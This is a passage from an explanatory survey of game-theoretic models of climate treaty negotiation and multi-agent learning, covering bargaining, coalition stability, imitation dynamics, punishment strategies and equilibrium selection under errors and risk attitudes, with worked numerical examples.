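No other fixed demand would earn a country more than 0.32, so no country has any regret, and the talks can keep failing 40 per cent of the time. Each country would gain by lowering its demand to 0.3 in the rounds that fail, but a no-regret rule compares past payoffs only with those from fixed demands. Permanent breakdown is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, because it is a Nash equilibrium.

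The guarantee also concerns average play. Milionis and colleagues note that play can cycle or even become chaotic from day to day while its average converges. A guarantee about averages may be acceptable for an agent that sets prices every morning, but it is less useful in treaty talks, which have to end with one set of commitments.

### Negotiators who predict each other's bids

Averaging past behaviour is a crude way to forecast what a rival government will do. Verendel and colleagues modelled climate talks between more sophisticated negotiators, who consider how the others are about to respond. In their model, catastrophic damage follows if total emissions pass a known threshold, which should favour agreement. Barrett had shown in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that a treaty can sustain the efficient outcome in this case if avoiding the catastrophe is worth far more than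 it costs, because a country that emitted more would bring the disaster on itself and nobody would have to punish it.

Verendel and his co-authors studied whether negotiators would reach an agreement, whereas Barrett's result is about whether one would hold. According to Ensia's *new climate talk model suggests more strategy means more catastrophe* (2015), countries of equal size made an opening offer, then raised or lowered it over several turns in response to the others. The researchers varied the number of countries and how many of them reasoned strategically, and ran each scenario 100,000 times. Agreement became rarer as either number increased. Some forms of deeper reasoning also made agreements unstable.

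An example with Smead and colleagues' payoffs, not those of Verendel's model, shows how this can happen. Three equal countries may again emit 1.5 in total, and each opens by demanding 0.52, just above its fair share of 0.5. A shallow reasoner expects each other country to demand the average of its own past demands. A deep reasoner assumes that the others are shallow, works out how they will reply, and chooses its best reply.

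1. After the opening round, a shallow reasoner expects the others to demand 1.04 between them. That leaves 0.46, so it cuts its demand to 0.46.
2. A deep reasoner foresees this. If the others are both about to drop to 0.46, there is room for 0.58, so it raises its demand although the total is already too high.
3. If only one country reasons deeply, its forecast is correct. The demands of 0.46, 0.46 and 0.58 add up to exactly 1.5, and the agreement holds.
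4. If all three reason deeply, each waits for cuts that nobody makes. They demand 0.58 each, then 0.70, then 0.90, and from the fifth round on they all demand 1.

| Number of deep reasoners | Total in round 2 | Total in round 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.38 | 1.56 | Agreement at 0.50 each in round 4 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | Agreement from round 2 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 1.68 | Total keeps rising until the shallow reasoner gives up in round 9 |
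| 3 | 1.74 | 2.10 | Breakdown |

A lone deep reasoner gets 0.58 while the others get 0.46, so each government has an incentive to think one step further than the rest. If they all do, the group does badly. Agreement is also unstable among three deep reasoners, because each responds to an average error of e with an error of 4e in the same direction, which pushes the average further from the target.

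Ruling out extreme opening positions helped in Verendel's model, as it did in Smead's. But it made up for only part of the harm done by deeper reasoning, according to Verendel's doctoral thesis, *Models of Cooperation, Learning and Catastrophic Risk* (2016). The example suggests that this is because moderate openings make the first error smaller but do not stop it from growing. In that example, three deep reasoners fail even when they open only 0.02 too high.

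How much this matters for real talks depends on what experienced negotiators are good at. According to the university's announcement, *New light shed on the challenge of climate negotiations* (2015), they reason more strategically than most people and are therefore better at predicting what others will do. In the example, deep reasoners fail because each one wrongly predicts that the others have not thought ahead. Negotiators who recognised each other as equally sophisticated could avoid this mistake, and they can also ask what the other side intends. The example therefore supports the claim that thinking ahead is dangerous when everyone does it and nobody allows for it, but not the broader claim that more strategy means more catastrophe.

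### Two bargainers who learn to share

In a smaller game, learning made agreement much more common. In *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game*, Guy, Homolová and Gaj (2022) had two computer agents divide 10 Czech crowns in each of 60 rounds, under the same rules as the cake division. Each agent planned ten rounds ahead, using a model of how its opponent would respond.

| What the agents knew | Average share of rounds with compatible demands | Lowest share in any setting |
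|---|---|---|
| No information about the opponent and no learning | 76.6% | 67% |
| Learning during the game | 92.2% | 52% |
| Learning, after 30 practice rounds | 97.5% | 52% |

Learning improved the average results but made the worst case worse. Each agent's reward combined its own profit with a penalty for any money that the two left unclaimed or claimed in excess, so the agents were not purely selfish. The averages cover eleven weights on that penalty for each agent. When both agents had a penalty weight of at least one half, they succeeded in every round without learning. Learning made the biggest difference at low weights, so the penalty does not explain all of the improvement.

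There are several reasons not to expect the same result in climate talks. In the two-player game, n − 1 is 1, so an overcorrection does not grow. An agent in that game also gets nothing from failure, whatever it demands, whereas in Smead's model a country that expects failure does better by demanding more. Finally, an agent that models how its opponent responds can use its demands to influence the opponent, which goes beyond learning in the sense of forecasting and replying.

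### Best replies in a climate-economy model

Countries can also abandon a cooperative plan as they learn. In *How Cooperation and Competition Arise in Regional Climate Policies*, Chen and Shi (2022) used RICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus that links the economies of 12 world regions to a shared climate. Each region chooses its investment and emissions cuts over 600 years to maximise its own population's welfare. Chen and Shi started from the plan that maximises a weighted sum of all regions' welfare. In each round, every region saw the others' plans and replaced its own with the best reply to them.

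After about five rounds the plans had almost stopped changing and were close to a Nash equilibrium, with much smaller emission cuts than in the cooperative plan. By 2620 the world had warmed by about 6°C, instead of about 3°C. A region pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with the other eleven. At 2°C of warming, for instance, damage in the model equals 0.56 per cent of output in the United States and 1.55 per cent in India.

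This failure differs from the one in Smead's model. The regions started at the cooperative plan, so they did not have to find it, but they left because it was not an equilibrium. Damage in RICE rises gradually with temperature instead of jumping at a target, which brings the game closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma. Changing the learning rule would not make the cooperative plan stable. Chen and Shi's procedure doubles the warming in their own simulation. They propose it for real negotiations because, they argue, perhaps rightly, regions are more likely to accept a result from which none of them can gain by departing.

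They also tried regions with limited foresight, which planned 25, 50 or 100 years ahead and assumed that the others would keep doing what they were doing. Warming was slightly higher than in the equilibrium of full-length plans, and highest with the shortest horizon, because regions that looked less far ahead ignored more of the damage. More foresight led to a better outcome, unlike in Verendel's model, but here it meant looking further into the future of the climate without predicting what rivals would do next.

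## Joining and leaving a treaty

The regions in Chen and Shi's simulation gave up the cooperative plan because each chose its own emissions. Members of a treaty can choose theirs together, but no country has to join. Economists who study environmental treaties therefore usually start with the decision to join. Carraro, Siniscalco and Barrett were among those who built models of this decision in the early 1990s, using an idea of stability from research on cartels.

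The standard model has two stages. Each country first decides, on its own, whether to join. The members then choose the emission cuts that maximize their total welfare, while each outsider does what is best for itself. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In the model, members always carry out their decisions, so a country can free ride only by staying out. The model is one-shot because countries decide on membership only once.

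### A treaty among 20 countries

Okada (2022), in *Global Climate Cooperation without Sanctions*, illustrates the model with a game in which costs and benefits are proportional to abatement. Suppose each of 20 countries can abate up to one unit. Each unit costs the country that abates it 3.5 and benefits all 20 countries by 1 each.

A country acting alone would give up 3.5 to gain 1, so it does not abate. In a treaty with k members, a unit of abatement is worth k to the members together, so they abate fully if there are at least four of them and not at all otherwise. When they abate, each member gets k − 3.5 and each outsider gets k.

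| Members | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 66 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 82.5 |
| 20 | 16.5 | – | 330 |

Only the treaty with four members is both active and stable. If one member left, the other three would stop abating, and the departing country's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0. An outsider that joined would get 1.5 instead of 4. Larger treaties are unstable because the remaining members would keep abating if one left. With all 20 countries in the treaty, for instance, a country that left would get 19 instead of 16.5. One-shot analysis therefore predicts some cooperation, but only a fifth of the welfare that full cooperation would bring.

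The one-shot game does not predict which four countries will join. There are 4,845 ways to choose four countries from 20, and each is a strict equilibrium. Every country would rather be one of the 16 outsiders, who get eight times as much as the members. Treaties with zero, one or two members are also equilibria, because one more signature would not bring the total to four. These equilibria are weak, because a country that joined would neither gain nor lose.

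Simple learning can fail to reach any of the 4,845 active four-member treaties. Suppose three countries have joined, and all countries then simultaneously choose their best reply to the others' last choices, keeping their current choice if they are indifferent. Each of the 17 outsiders would gain 0.5 by becoming the fourth member, so they all join. Each of the 20 members then sees that the other 19 would continue the treaty without it, so they all leave. No country can then start an active treaty alone, so the treaty stays empty. If the countries took turns instead, the first outsider to move would join and the rest would stay out.

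### The paradox of international agreements

In Okada's game, the number of members in the stable treaty is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of abatement divided by the benefit to one country. A lower cost makes global cooperation more valuable, but it also lets a smaller group profit from abating, so some members can leave a large treaty while the rest keep abating. The next table varies only the cost, with 20 countries and a benefit of 1 as before.

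| Cost of a unit | Members of the stable treaty | Total welfare | Total welfare if all 20 abate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 37 | 370 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 66 | 330 |
| 10.5 | 11 | 104.5 | 190 |
| 19.5 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

All countries join a treaty only when they have almost nothing to gain from it, which economists call the paradox of international agreements. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) finds the same pattern in a Prisoner's Dilemma with many countries, where a treaty can sustain full cooperation among about 200 countries only if the total gains from it are small.

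Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Before the Kyoto talks, some delegates wanted to use it as a model for a climate treaty. Barrett thought this could work only if the payoffs were favourable. He also pointed out that the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries that stay out, whereas the Kyoto Protocol has nothing to deter free riders. Okada notes that trade sanctions have their own free-rider problem, because each member would prefer the others to bear the cost of imposing them.

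### What makes larger treaties stable

The paradox depends partly on how the cost of abatement rises. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (2019) reports that the stable treaty has two or three members in the usual model, where the cost of each further unit of abatement rises at a constant rate. Larger treaties can be stable if that cost rises more slowly as countries abate more, but a new member then joins only if the existing members respond by abating many times as much as before. In one case with 100 countries, the stable treaty has 23 members, and the other 22 abate 130 times as much once the last one joins. Abatement would keep growing steeply if more countries joined, but no country can abate more than it emits even when all 100 are members, so a treaty of 23 abates practically nothing.

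A treaty can also attract more members by asking less of them. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021), motivated by the Paris Agreement, models treaties in which each member gives the others' welfare less weight than its own. In the model, loose treaties attract more members than strict ones and produce higher welfare, but they don't last as long.

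The 20-country game is one example. Suppose each member gives every other member's welfare 40 per cent of the weight it gives its own. The members of a seven-country treaty would no longer find it worthwhile to abate, but those of an eight-country treaty would. The stable treaty therefore has eight members, and total welfare doubles to 132. With a weight of 13.5 per cent, only a treaty of all 20 countries abates. That treaty is stable because it would end if any country left.

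That treaty would be very hard to reach, because the looser rule makes the best outcome stable by making every smaller treaty useless. With 18 members or fewer, no country gains by joining on its own, so every treaty from zero to 18 members is a weak equilibrium.

Okada's solution is to make membership permanent and let members pay others to join. In the game with a cost of 3.5, a fifth country gets 4 as an outsider. A five-member treaty is worth 7.5 in total to its members, so the first four can pay the newcomer enough to give it slightly more than 4 and still have about 0.87 each, up from 0.5. The same reasoning works for every later newcomer. Okada proves for a much wider class of games that the treaty grows this way until it includes every country, and that if countries are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which they all join at once.

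This solves the problems of both reaching and keeping full cooperation, but mainly because members cannot leave. If they could, one of the first four could give up its 0.87 and collect 4 as an outsider. Okada assumes that some outside mechanism makes the members' decisions binding, but states have seldom accepted one.

### When countries copy the more successful

Governments may also decide whether to join by looking at how members and outsiders are doing. Evolutionary game theorists represent this kind of imitation with the replicator equation. If x is the share of a large population that cooperates, it changes at the rate

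dx/dt = x(1 − x)(fC − fD),

where fC is the average payoff of those who cooperate and fD the average payoff of those who do not. Cooperation spreads if it pays better than average and shrinks if it pays worse. The factor x(1 − x) makes the change slow when nearly everyone behaves alike, because there are few examples of the other behaviour to copy.

A member of the treaty of four that copies the highest earners will leave, because each member gets 0.5 and can see outsiders getting 4. Its best reply would be to stay, since its departure would end the treaty and leave it with nothing.

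The replicator equation gives a similar result for a large population that meets in random groups of 20. A country gains 0.5 by joining if exactly three others join, loses 2.5 if four or more do, and is otherwise unaffected. Membership settles where the expected gains and losses balance, at about 4 per cent of countries by hand calculation. Fewer than one group in a hundred then has an active treaty. The one-shot game also has this equilibrium, where every country joins at random with the same small probability. Average total welfare is only 0.6, compared with 66 in the usual one-shot prediction of four members. Imitation leads to much less cooperation than that prediction because countries have no way to settle which four will join.

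Differences between countries can change which equilibrium they reach through imitation. In evolutionary treaty models with separate rich and poor populations, payments from poor to rich can raise every country's payoff, though they widen the gap between the two groups. These payments can also remove the starting points from which imitation leads to the worse of two equilibria. In these models, treaties that make rich polluters pay may therefore leave everyone worse off. It is worth checking how much this result depends on the payoffs before basing policy on it.

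### The risk of a collective loss

Imitation can sustain much more cooperation when failure brings a sudden loss. In *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons*, Santos and Pacheco (2011) studied a game that experimenters had already tried with people. Each of the N players in a group has the same endowment, b, and a cooperator gives up a fraction c of it. If at least M players cooperate, everyone keeps what they have left. If fewer do, everyone loses what they have left with probability r.

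A contribution makes a difference only if exactly M − 1 of the other players cooperate. When the share of cooperators in the population is x, the probability of this is

Γ(x) = [(N − 1)! / ((M − 1)!(N − M)!)] × x^(M − 1) × (1 − x)^(N − M),

and the difference between the two average payoffs is

fC − fD = b[rΓ(x) − c].

Cooperation spreads when the risk multiplied by the chance of being decisive is greater than the cost. When cooperators are rare, one more contribution will not reach the target, and when they are common, the group will probably reach it anyway. So if the risk is high enough, costs and benefits balance at two levels of cooperation. The lower level is a tipping point, below which cooperation dies out. From any level between this point and full cooperation, the population moves to the upper level, where cooperators and free riders coexist.

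The following table shows the results of these formulas for c = 0.1. The last column gives the proportion of groups that reach the target once the population has settled at the upper point.

| Group size | Cooperators needed | Risk | Tipping point | Stable share of cooperators | Groups that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0.25 | – | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 58% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 86% |
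| 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 95% |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 99% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 97% |
| 24 | 2 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.15 | 89% |
| 24 | 12 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 85% |

Higher risk helps cooperation by lowering the tipping point and raising the stable share. A higher threshold has mixed effects. If five of six players must cooperate instead of three, nearly everyone eventually does, but only if at least 43 per cent cooperate at the start.

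Santos and Pacheco conclude that cooperation does better in small groups. The table supports this most clearly when the threshold grows with the group. If half the players must cooperate, the tipping point rises from 0.04 in groups of four to 0.38 in groups of 24. In groups of more than 64, cooperation does not survive at this cost and risk, because one player's choice too rarely determines whether the group reaches the threshold. If the threshold stays at two players, the share of cooperators also falls sharply as groups grow, but mainly because a large group needs a smaller share of them, and the success rate falls only from 97 to 89 per cent.

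Santos and Pacheco suggest from this result that regional agreements may work better than world summits. This applies better to problems that a region can solve alone than to climate change. In the model, a group that reaches its target is safe whatever the other groups do, whereas a region that cuts its emissions still suffers if the rest of the world does not. Santos and Pacheco also found that cooperation improved when groups differed in size and some players belonged to many of them. These well-connected players can earn more in large groups, where the target is easier to reach, and others then copy them.

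Whether imitation produces more cooperation here than one-shot analysis predicts depends on how one interprets the one-shot game. Santos and Pacheco write that rational players would all defect, because a defector always does better than a cooperator in the same group. If so, imitation produces far more cooperation. But a player choosing a best reply compares its payoff with what it would get by switching, not with what its neighbour gets. If exactly three of six players cooperate and r is greater than c, a cooperator who stopped would save c but expect to lose more, so this is a strict equilibrium. *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* likewise finds three equilibria in a two-player version when the risk is high enough.

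Under imitation with r = 1, an average of 4.4 of the six players contribute, more than in the equilibrium where exactly three cooperate. Success is less certain than in that equilibrium, however, because 5 per cent of groups miss the target. A population that starts below the tipping point ends with no cooperation. Santos and Pacheco found that the tipping point mattered little in a population of 50 when risk was high and players made occasional errors, because chance moved the population past it.

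The prospect of cooperation is less hopeful if risk and cost respond to what players do. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) models cooperation, risk and cost as changing together. Cooperation could last in this model, but so could the worst case, in which nobody cooperates and the risk and the cost of cooperating are both at their highest. High risk alone therefore does not guarantee that players will start to cooperate.

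### Countries that foresee who will follow

The imitators in these models do not consider how their own choice will affect later membership. *Evolutionary Farsightedness in International Environmental Agreements* (2013) adds countries that do. It combines a replicator rule for the number of members with a stock of pollution that builds up over time, and finds that this foresight helps treaties form and remain stable.

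The treaty of four suggests why. A member that copies the best earners leaves because outsiders get 4. A member that foresees the treaty's collapse stays because it would soon get nothing if it left. In this example, foresight only brings the outcome back to the one-shot prediction. A country in a treaty of 20 would still leave if it expected the other 19 to remain, but might stay if it expected them to leave too.

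In Verendel's model, negotiators thought ahead to predict each other's bids, and this made agreement less likely. Here, a country thinks ahead to the damage its own departure would do, which gives it a reason to stay.

### Punishing countries that fall short

Repeated-game strategies such as grim can also lead to full cooperation, but Barrett argues that countries must be willing to carry out the punishment they threaten. Suppose all 20 countries in the earlier example are abating and one cheats. As punishment, it must abate alone for a round while the others pause. Each of the others gets 1 in that round, but would get 16.5 if they forgave the cheat and all 20 resumed abating immediately. They would rather forgive, and a country that knows this has little reason to fear being punished for cheating.

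With four countries, a pause gives each punisher 1 and an immediate return to cooperation gives each 0.5, so the threat is credible. With five, the punishers do better by returning immediately. The limit is the same as in the one-shot treaty, and Barrett shows that this holds generally when the cost of taking part does not depend on how many countries do. Even if members always kept their word, no more countries would join, because the threat needed to stop them from leaving is already enough to stop them from cheating.

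Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, avoid this limit by changing the punishment. Barrett's countries either cooperate or defect, so punishing one of them reduces total abatement. Under the strategy that Heitzig and his co-authors call Linear Compensation, the total stays the same and the country that fell short has to do more of it. Each country begins with an agreed target, and its obligation in the next round is

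target + factor × (its own shortfall − the average shortfall).

Suppose three countries each have a target of 10, the factor is 1.5, and country A delivers only 4.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Delivered in round 1 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 24 |
| Obligation in round 2 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Obligation in round 3, if all comply | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

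B and C benefit from the punishment, so A cannot persuade them to overlook what it did. Small errors bring small penalties, and the countries return to their targets as soon as A has made up for its shortfall. If the factor is large enough, no country or group can gain by departing from the strategy, however many countries there are. When all countries benefit equally from abatement, a factor above 1/δ is enough, where δ is again the weight countries give to the next round. A factor of 1.5 therefore works if δ is above two thirds.

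The proof needs strong assumptions. Countries must see one another's contributions and face the same cost for one more unit of abatement, as they might with a well-functioning market in emission permits. The strategy must also be able to keep raising the obligation of a country that keeps falling short. In the 20-country example, every country is already abating as much as possible, so one that falls short cannot be given a larger obligation. Heitzig and colleagues accept that when abatement is limited in this way, the result depends on the costs, the benefits and the value of δ.

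As with grim, the rounds must also have no known end. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) proposes deposits that give countries something to lose in the final rounds. In the basic version, any cheating ends all abatement, which hurts everyone. In a milder version, some countries keep abating, but the cheat then benefits from their efforts, so deterring cheating requires a larger reward at the end.

None of these strategies accounts for how countries come to adopt it. Okada objects that a country may prefer to stay outside the punishment scheme if the others will cooperate without it, so the incentive to free-ride returns when countries decide whether to join the scheme. Linear Compensation also works for any division of the total into national targets. Heitzig and colleagues acknowledge that choosing among these divisions is a problem of equilibrium selection, and they leave it to negotiations before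 the strategy starts. In Smead and colleagues' model, talks broke down during this kind of bargaining over shares.

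## Which equilibrium lasts when agents sometimes make mistakes

The countries in Smead and colleagues' model always follow their learning rule exactly, so once they settle on an equilibrium they never leave it. Real agents sometimes misread a situation or try something new. One such deviation rarely matters, but several at once can move a group from one equilibrium to another. If some equilibria take more deviations to upset than others, the group will in the long run spend most of its time at the one that takes the most, wherever it started. Game theorists use this idea to select among equilibria without knowing how the players began.

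### How much confidence a better standard needs

Suppose each agent in a group can either adopt a new shared standard or keep its old format. An agent that adopts the standard gets a payoff of 4 if all the others adopt it too, and 0 otherwise. An agent that keeps its old format gets 3 whatever the others do. There are two strict equilibria, one where everyone adopts the standard and one where nobody does, and all the agents prefer the first.

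With two agents, adopting is worth 4p, where p is the probability that the other agent adopts. This is at least 3 only if p is 0.75 or more. With ten agents, an adopter needs all nine others to adopt. If they decide independently, adopting is worth 4p⁹, so p must be at least 0.97 for adopting to be worth 3. If an agent is 90 per cent sure that each of the others will adopt, the chance that all nine will is only 39 per cent, and adopting is worth about 1.55.

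Everyone adopting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, because it gives every agent a higher payoff than everyone keeping the old format. Keeping the old format is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two players and two options, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either option. Against such an opponent, adopting is worth 2 on average and keeping the old format is worth 3. Equivalently, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one a player would lose more by abandoning alone. A player would lose 3 by abandoning the old format (3 − 0) and 1 by abandoning the new standard (4 − 3). *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) gives the version for players with different payoffs, which multiplies the two players' losses at each equilibrium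 and compares the products.

A risk-dominant choice need not have the better worst case (the maximin property), though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose two hunters get 4 each for a joint stag, a lone stag hunter gets 0, a lone hare hunter gets 1, and two hare hunters get 2 each. Hare has the better worst case, 1 rather than 0. But a hunter loses 3 by switching away from a joint stag hunt and only 2 by switching away from a joint hare hunt, so stag is risk-dominant. Testing for risk dominance also requires payoffs that are real amounts. The payoffs in the climate stag hunt described earlier are only ranks, and treating them as amounts gives an exact tie.

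### Counting the errors that end a convention

Suppose 100 agents meet in random pairs and play the two-agent version. Each agent usually plays its best reply to the current mix of choices, but with a small probability ε it picks the other option. A convention is a state in which all agents play the same equilibrium and which only errors can disturb.

Adopting is the best reply as long as more than 75 per cent of agents adopt, so it takes 25 simultaneous errors to bring the new standard to its tipping point and 75 to do the same to the old format. The chances of these two events are proportional to ε²⁵ and ε⁷⁵. If ε is one in a hundred, the first is 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the second. The group will sometimes leave each convention, but it will return to the old format far more easily than it leaves it.

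An outcome is stochastically stable if the share of time the group spends there does not shrink to zero as errors become rarer. In this example, only the old format is stochastically stable. More generally, when a large population chooses between two options in a symmetric game, only the risk-dominant equilibrium lasts, provided all errors are equally likely and agents care only about average payoffs. This is because more than half the population must err to end it.

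The result is more lopsided when the standard works only if all ten members of a group adopt it. If one agent reverts to the old format by mistake, adopting becomes worthless to the other nine. But when everyone uses the old format, nine agents must adopt the standard by mistake before the tenth has any reason to join them.

With only two agents, each responding to the other's last choice, one error is enough to end either convention, because the other agent will follow it. Which convention lasts longer therefore depends on which errors are more likely.

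### Choosing the outcome by choosing the learning rule

One common answer is that agents make an error less often when it would lose them more payoff. Under log-linear learning, one agent at a time revises its choice, and it picks an option that loses it d in payoff with probability roughly εᵈ. In the two-agent example, an agent that makes an error loses 1 when both have adopted the standard and 3 when both use the old format. With ε = 0.1, the pair spends 98.8 per cent of its time with the old format and 1 per cent with the new standard. With ten agents, the state in which nobody adopts is 10²⁶ times as likely as the state in which everyone does.

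*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) extends such rules to reinforcement learners, which adjust their behaviour to raise their own reward. These learners play games with several stages, so the value of a choice also depends on what the agents do later. One part of the algorithm estimates the long-run value of every combination of choices. Another part applies a learning rule to these values as if they were the payoffs of a one-shot game. Zhang and colleagues proved that the long-run outcome then has the same properties that the rule guarantees in one-shot games.

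Two learning rules led agents to different outcomes in a stag hunt with two stages. To catch the stag, both hunters must choose it in both stages, which earns each of them 3.75. Hares are worth 2 in total, and the hunters share them if both choose hare. Over 100 trials of 10,000 steps each, log-linear learning led the agents to hare. A rule that game theorists had designed to reach the best joint outcome led them to stag.

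Zhang and colleagues describe hare as the risk-dominant equilibrium. This is correct if a lone hunter keeps the full 2 and the hunters can still catch hares in the second stage. By hand calculation, a hunter who switches alone in the first stage then loses 0.75 by abandoning the stag and 1 by abandoning the hare. If no hares were left by the second stage, the losses would be 1.75 and 1, and stag would be risk-dominant.

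The rule that reaches stag gives each agent a mood. A content agent almost always repeats its last choice, while a discontent agent chooses at random. After any change, an agent becomes content with probability ε^(1 − r), where r is its payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose catching the stag together is worth 1, sharing a hare is worth 0.5, and ε is 0.01. Two agents that catch the stag always become content, whereas two that share a hare both become content with probability 0.01. Once content, they leave either outcome only through a rare experiment. The pair therefore spends most of its time at the outcome with the highest total payoff.

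This outcome may not be an equilibrium. If the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are real amounts, two countries that followed the rule would mostly abate, because joint abatement has the highest total payoff. But each could gain by switching to an ordinary best reply. A company could install the rule in all of its own agents, but rival companies would have a reason to give their agents a different one. A related rule avoids this by selecting the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

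The guarantee for both rules also requires every group of agents to be affected by what the others do. The standard described above violates this condition, since an agent with the old format gets 3 whatever the rest choose. Its payoff stays the same when others experiment with the new standard, so it cannot learn from them that anything better is available. A completely safe fallback may therefore be harder to escape than a hare hunt in which the hunters compete.

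### Agents that dislike or seek risk

Attitudes to risk can also change which equilibrium lasts. Mohammadi and her co-authors give every agent a number β that describes how it values a gamble. An agent values an uncertain payoff R at

(1/β) log E[e^(βR)],

where E is the average over what the opponent might do. If β is positive, high payoffs get extra weight and the agent seeks risk. If it is negative, low payoffs get extra weight and the agent avoids risk. At β = 0, only the average matters.

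When the payoff-dominant equilibrium and the maximin equilibrium differ, Mohammadi and colleagues prove that there is a single critical value of β. Above it, the payoff-dominant equilibrium lasts in large populations, and below it the maximin equilibrium does. This holds both when all errors are equally likely and when errors that reduce an agent's payoff more are rarer, but the critical value may differ between the two cases. If the same equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and maximin, it lasts whatever the agents' attitude to risk.

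The paper's example is a game in which two agents get 4 each if both choose the first option and 3 each if both choose the second. If they mismatch, the agent that chose the first option gets 0 and the other gets 2. The second option is safer by both tests. It has the better worst case, and it is risk-dominant because an agent loses 3 by being the only one to switch away from it, compared with 2 for the first option. With equally likely errors, the formula gives a critical β of about 0.28.

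For the new standard that pays 4 against a safe 3, the critical value is higher, about 0.61. An agent with this value considers an even chance of 4 or nothing as good as a sure 3, although the gamble pays only 2 on average. The new standard lasts only among agents at least this risk-seeking, and few designers would want an agent to favor risk this much in its other decisions.

In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents with different levels of risk aversion to play a stag hunt on a 9-by-9 grid. The least risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stag and earned a team return near 60, while the most risk-averse pairs learned to hunt hare and earned about 20.

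Neither equilibrium is risk-dominant under the paper's payoff table, although the paper calls hare risk-dominant. Two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, and two who both hunt hare get 2 each. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 2. A player therefore loses 2 by deviating alone from either equilibrium. In Mohammadi's formula, the critical β for these payoffs is zero, so even slight risk aversion should favour hare, while risk-neutral agents have no reason to prefer either. The agents in the experiment also had to move around the grid and collect resources, which the table leaves out.

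Gonzales and colleagues also made one partner act erratically after training. The hare hunters kept most of their earlier return, because hunting hare does not require a reliable partner, while the stag hunters' return fell sharply. However, the hare hunters' earlier return was only about a third of the stag hunters'. Risk aversion protects agents from an unreliable partner, but it also makes them give up the better outcome they could reach with a reliable one.

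### How errors settle a division between two parties

In the stag hunt, both parties prefer the same equilibrium, and the only question is how far to trust each other. When they divide a fixed amount, every division that uses up the whole amount is an equilibrium, and each party prefers a different one. The economist Peyton Young's 1993 paper *An evolutionary model of bargaining* applied error counting to this division problem.

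In Young's model, the parties play the Nash demand game repeatedly. Before each round, each party looks at a random sample of recent demands, estimates how likely each of its own possible demands is to succeed, and makes the one with the highest expected payoff. Young called this adaptive play. It resembles fictitious play, but each party sees only part of the recent record. Occasionally, a party makes a mistake and demands something else.

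Suppose two parties divide 100 units, can demand only whole units, and care only about how much they get. They have settled on 70 for one and 30 for the other. If the poorer party mistakenly demands 31 in a fraction p of the rounds that the richer one samples, the richer party can keep demanding 70 and succeed in the remaining rounds, or demand 69 and always succeed. It lowers its demand once p reaches 1/70, which takes three errors in a sample of 210 rounds. The poorer party lowers its demand once the richer party's errors reach 1/30 of its sample, which takes seven. At an even split, either party does so at 1/50, which takes five. The even split is therefore harder to disturb than 70–30, because the party with the larger share loses proportionally less by conceding a unit.

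Mistakenly asking for too little hardly matters. At the even split, a party would start demanding 51 only if its opponent had made this mistake in 98 per cent of the sampled rounds.

If a party values money less the more of it it has, the units do not all count equally. In general, a party with share x and payoff function u gives in when the fraction of errors reaches

1 − u(x − 1)/u(x).

The sturdiest division makes this fraction as nearly equal as possible for the two parties. As the units become smaller, it approaches the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over having no deal. John Nash derived this solution from properties that a reasonable settlement should have. In Young's model, the parties reach it without knowing anything about each other's payoffs. If one party values money in proportion to the amount and the other in proportion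 to its square root, the first gets two thirds and the second gets one third, because the second loses less by conceding a unit and so gives in sooner.

### Demands by three or more players

*An Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Agastya, 1994) extended the approach to larger groups. Each player supplies an input to production and demands a share of the output. A subgroup can go ahead without the others if its members' demands add up to no more than it can produce alone.

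A division is in the core if it adds up to what the whole group can produce and no subgroup could produce more on its own than its members receive. Suppose three players can produce 100 together, any two can produce 40, and one alone can produce nothing. A division of 60, 20 and 20 is in the core, because the last two players receive exactly the 40 they could produce without the first. A division of 70, 15 and 15 is not in the core, because the last two players receive only 30 when they could produce 40 on their own.

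Agastya showed that, even without errors, adaptive play is certain to reach a core division eventually, provided that players contribute at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one and each player samples only a small part of the record. For three players, a third of the record is small enough. For any number of players n, the proof works if each samples at most 2/(n² − n + 4) of the record, which is about 3 per cent for eight players.

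Small samples help because players do not all have to react to the same events. In the proof, one player sees the latest demands and adjusts while the others are still responding to older ones. Random sampling therefore lets players take turns adjusting without coordinating, which avoids the kind of overcorrection seen in Smead and colleagues' model. The theorem does not establish how long this takes.

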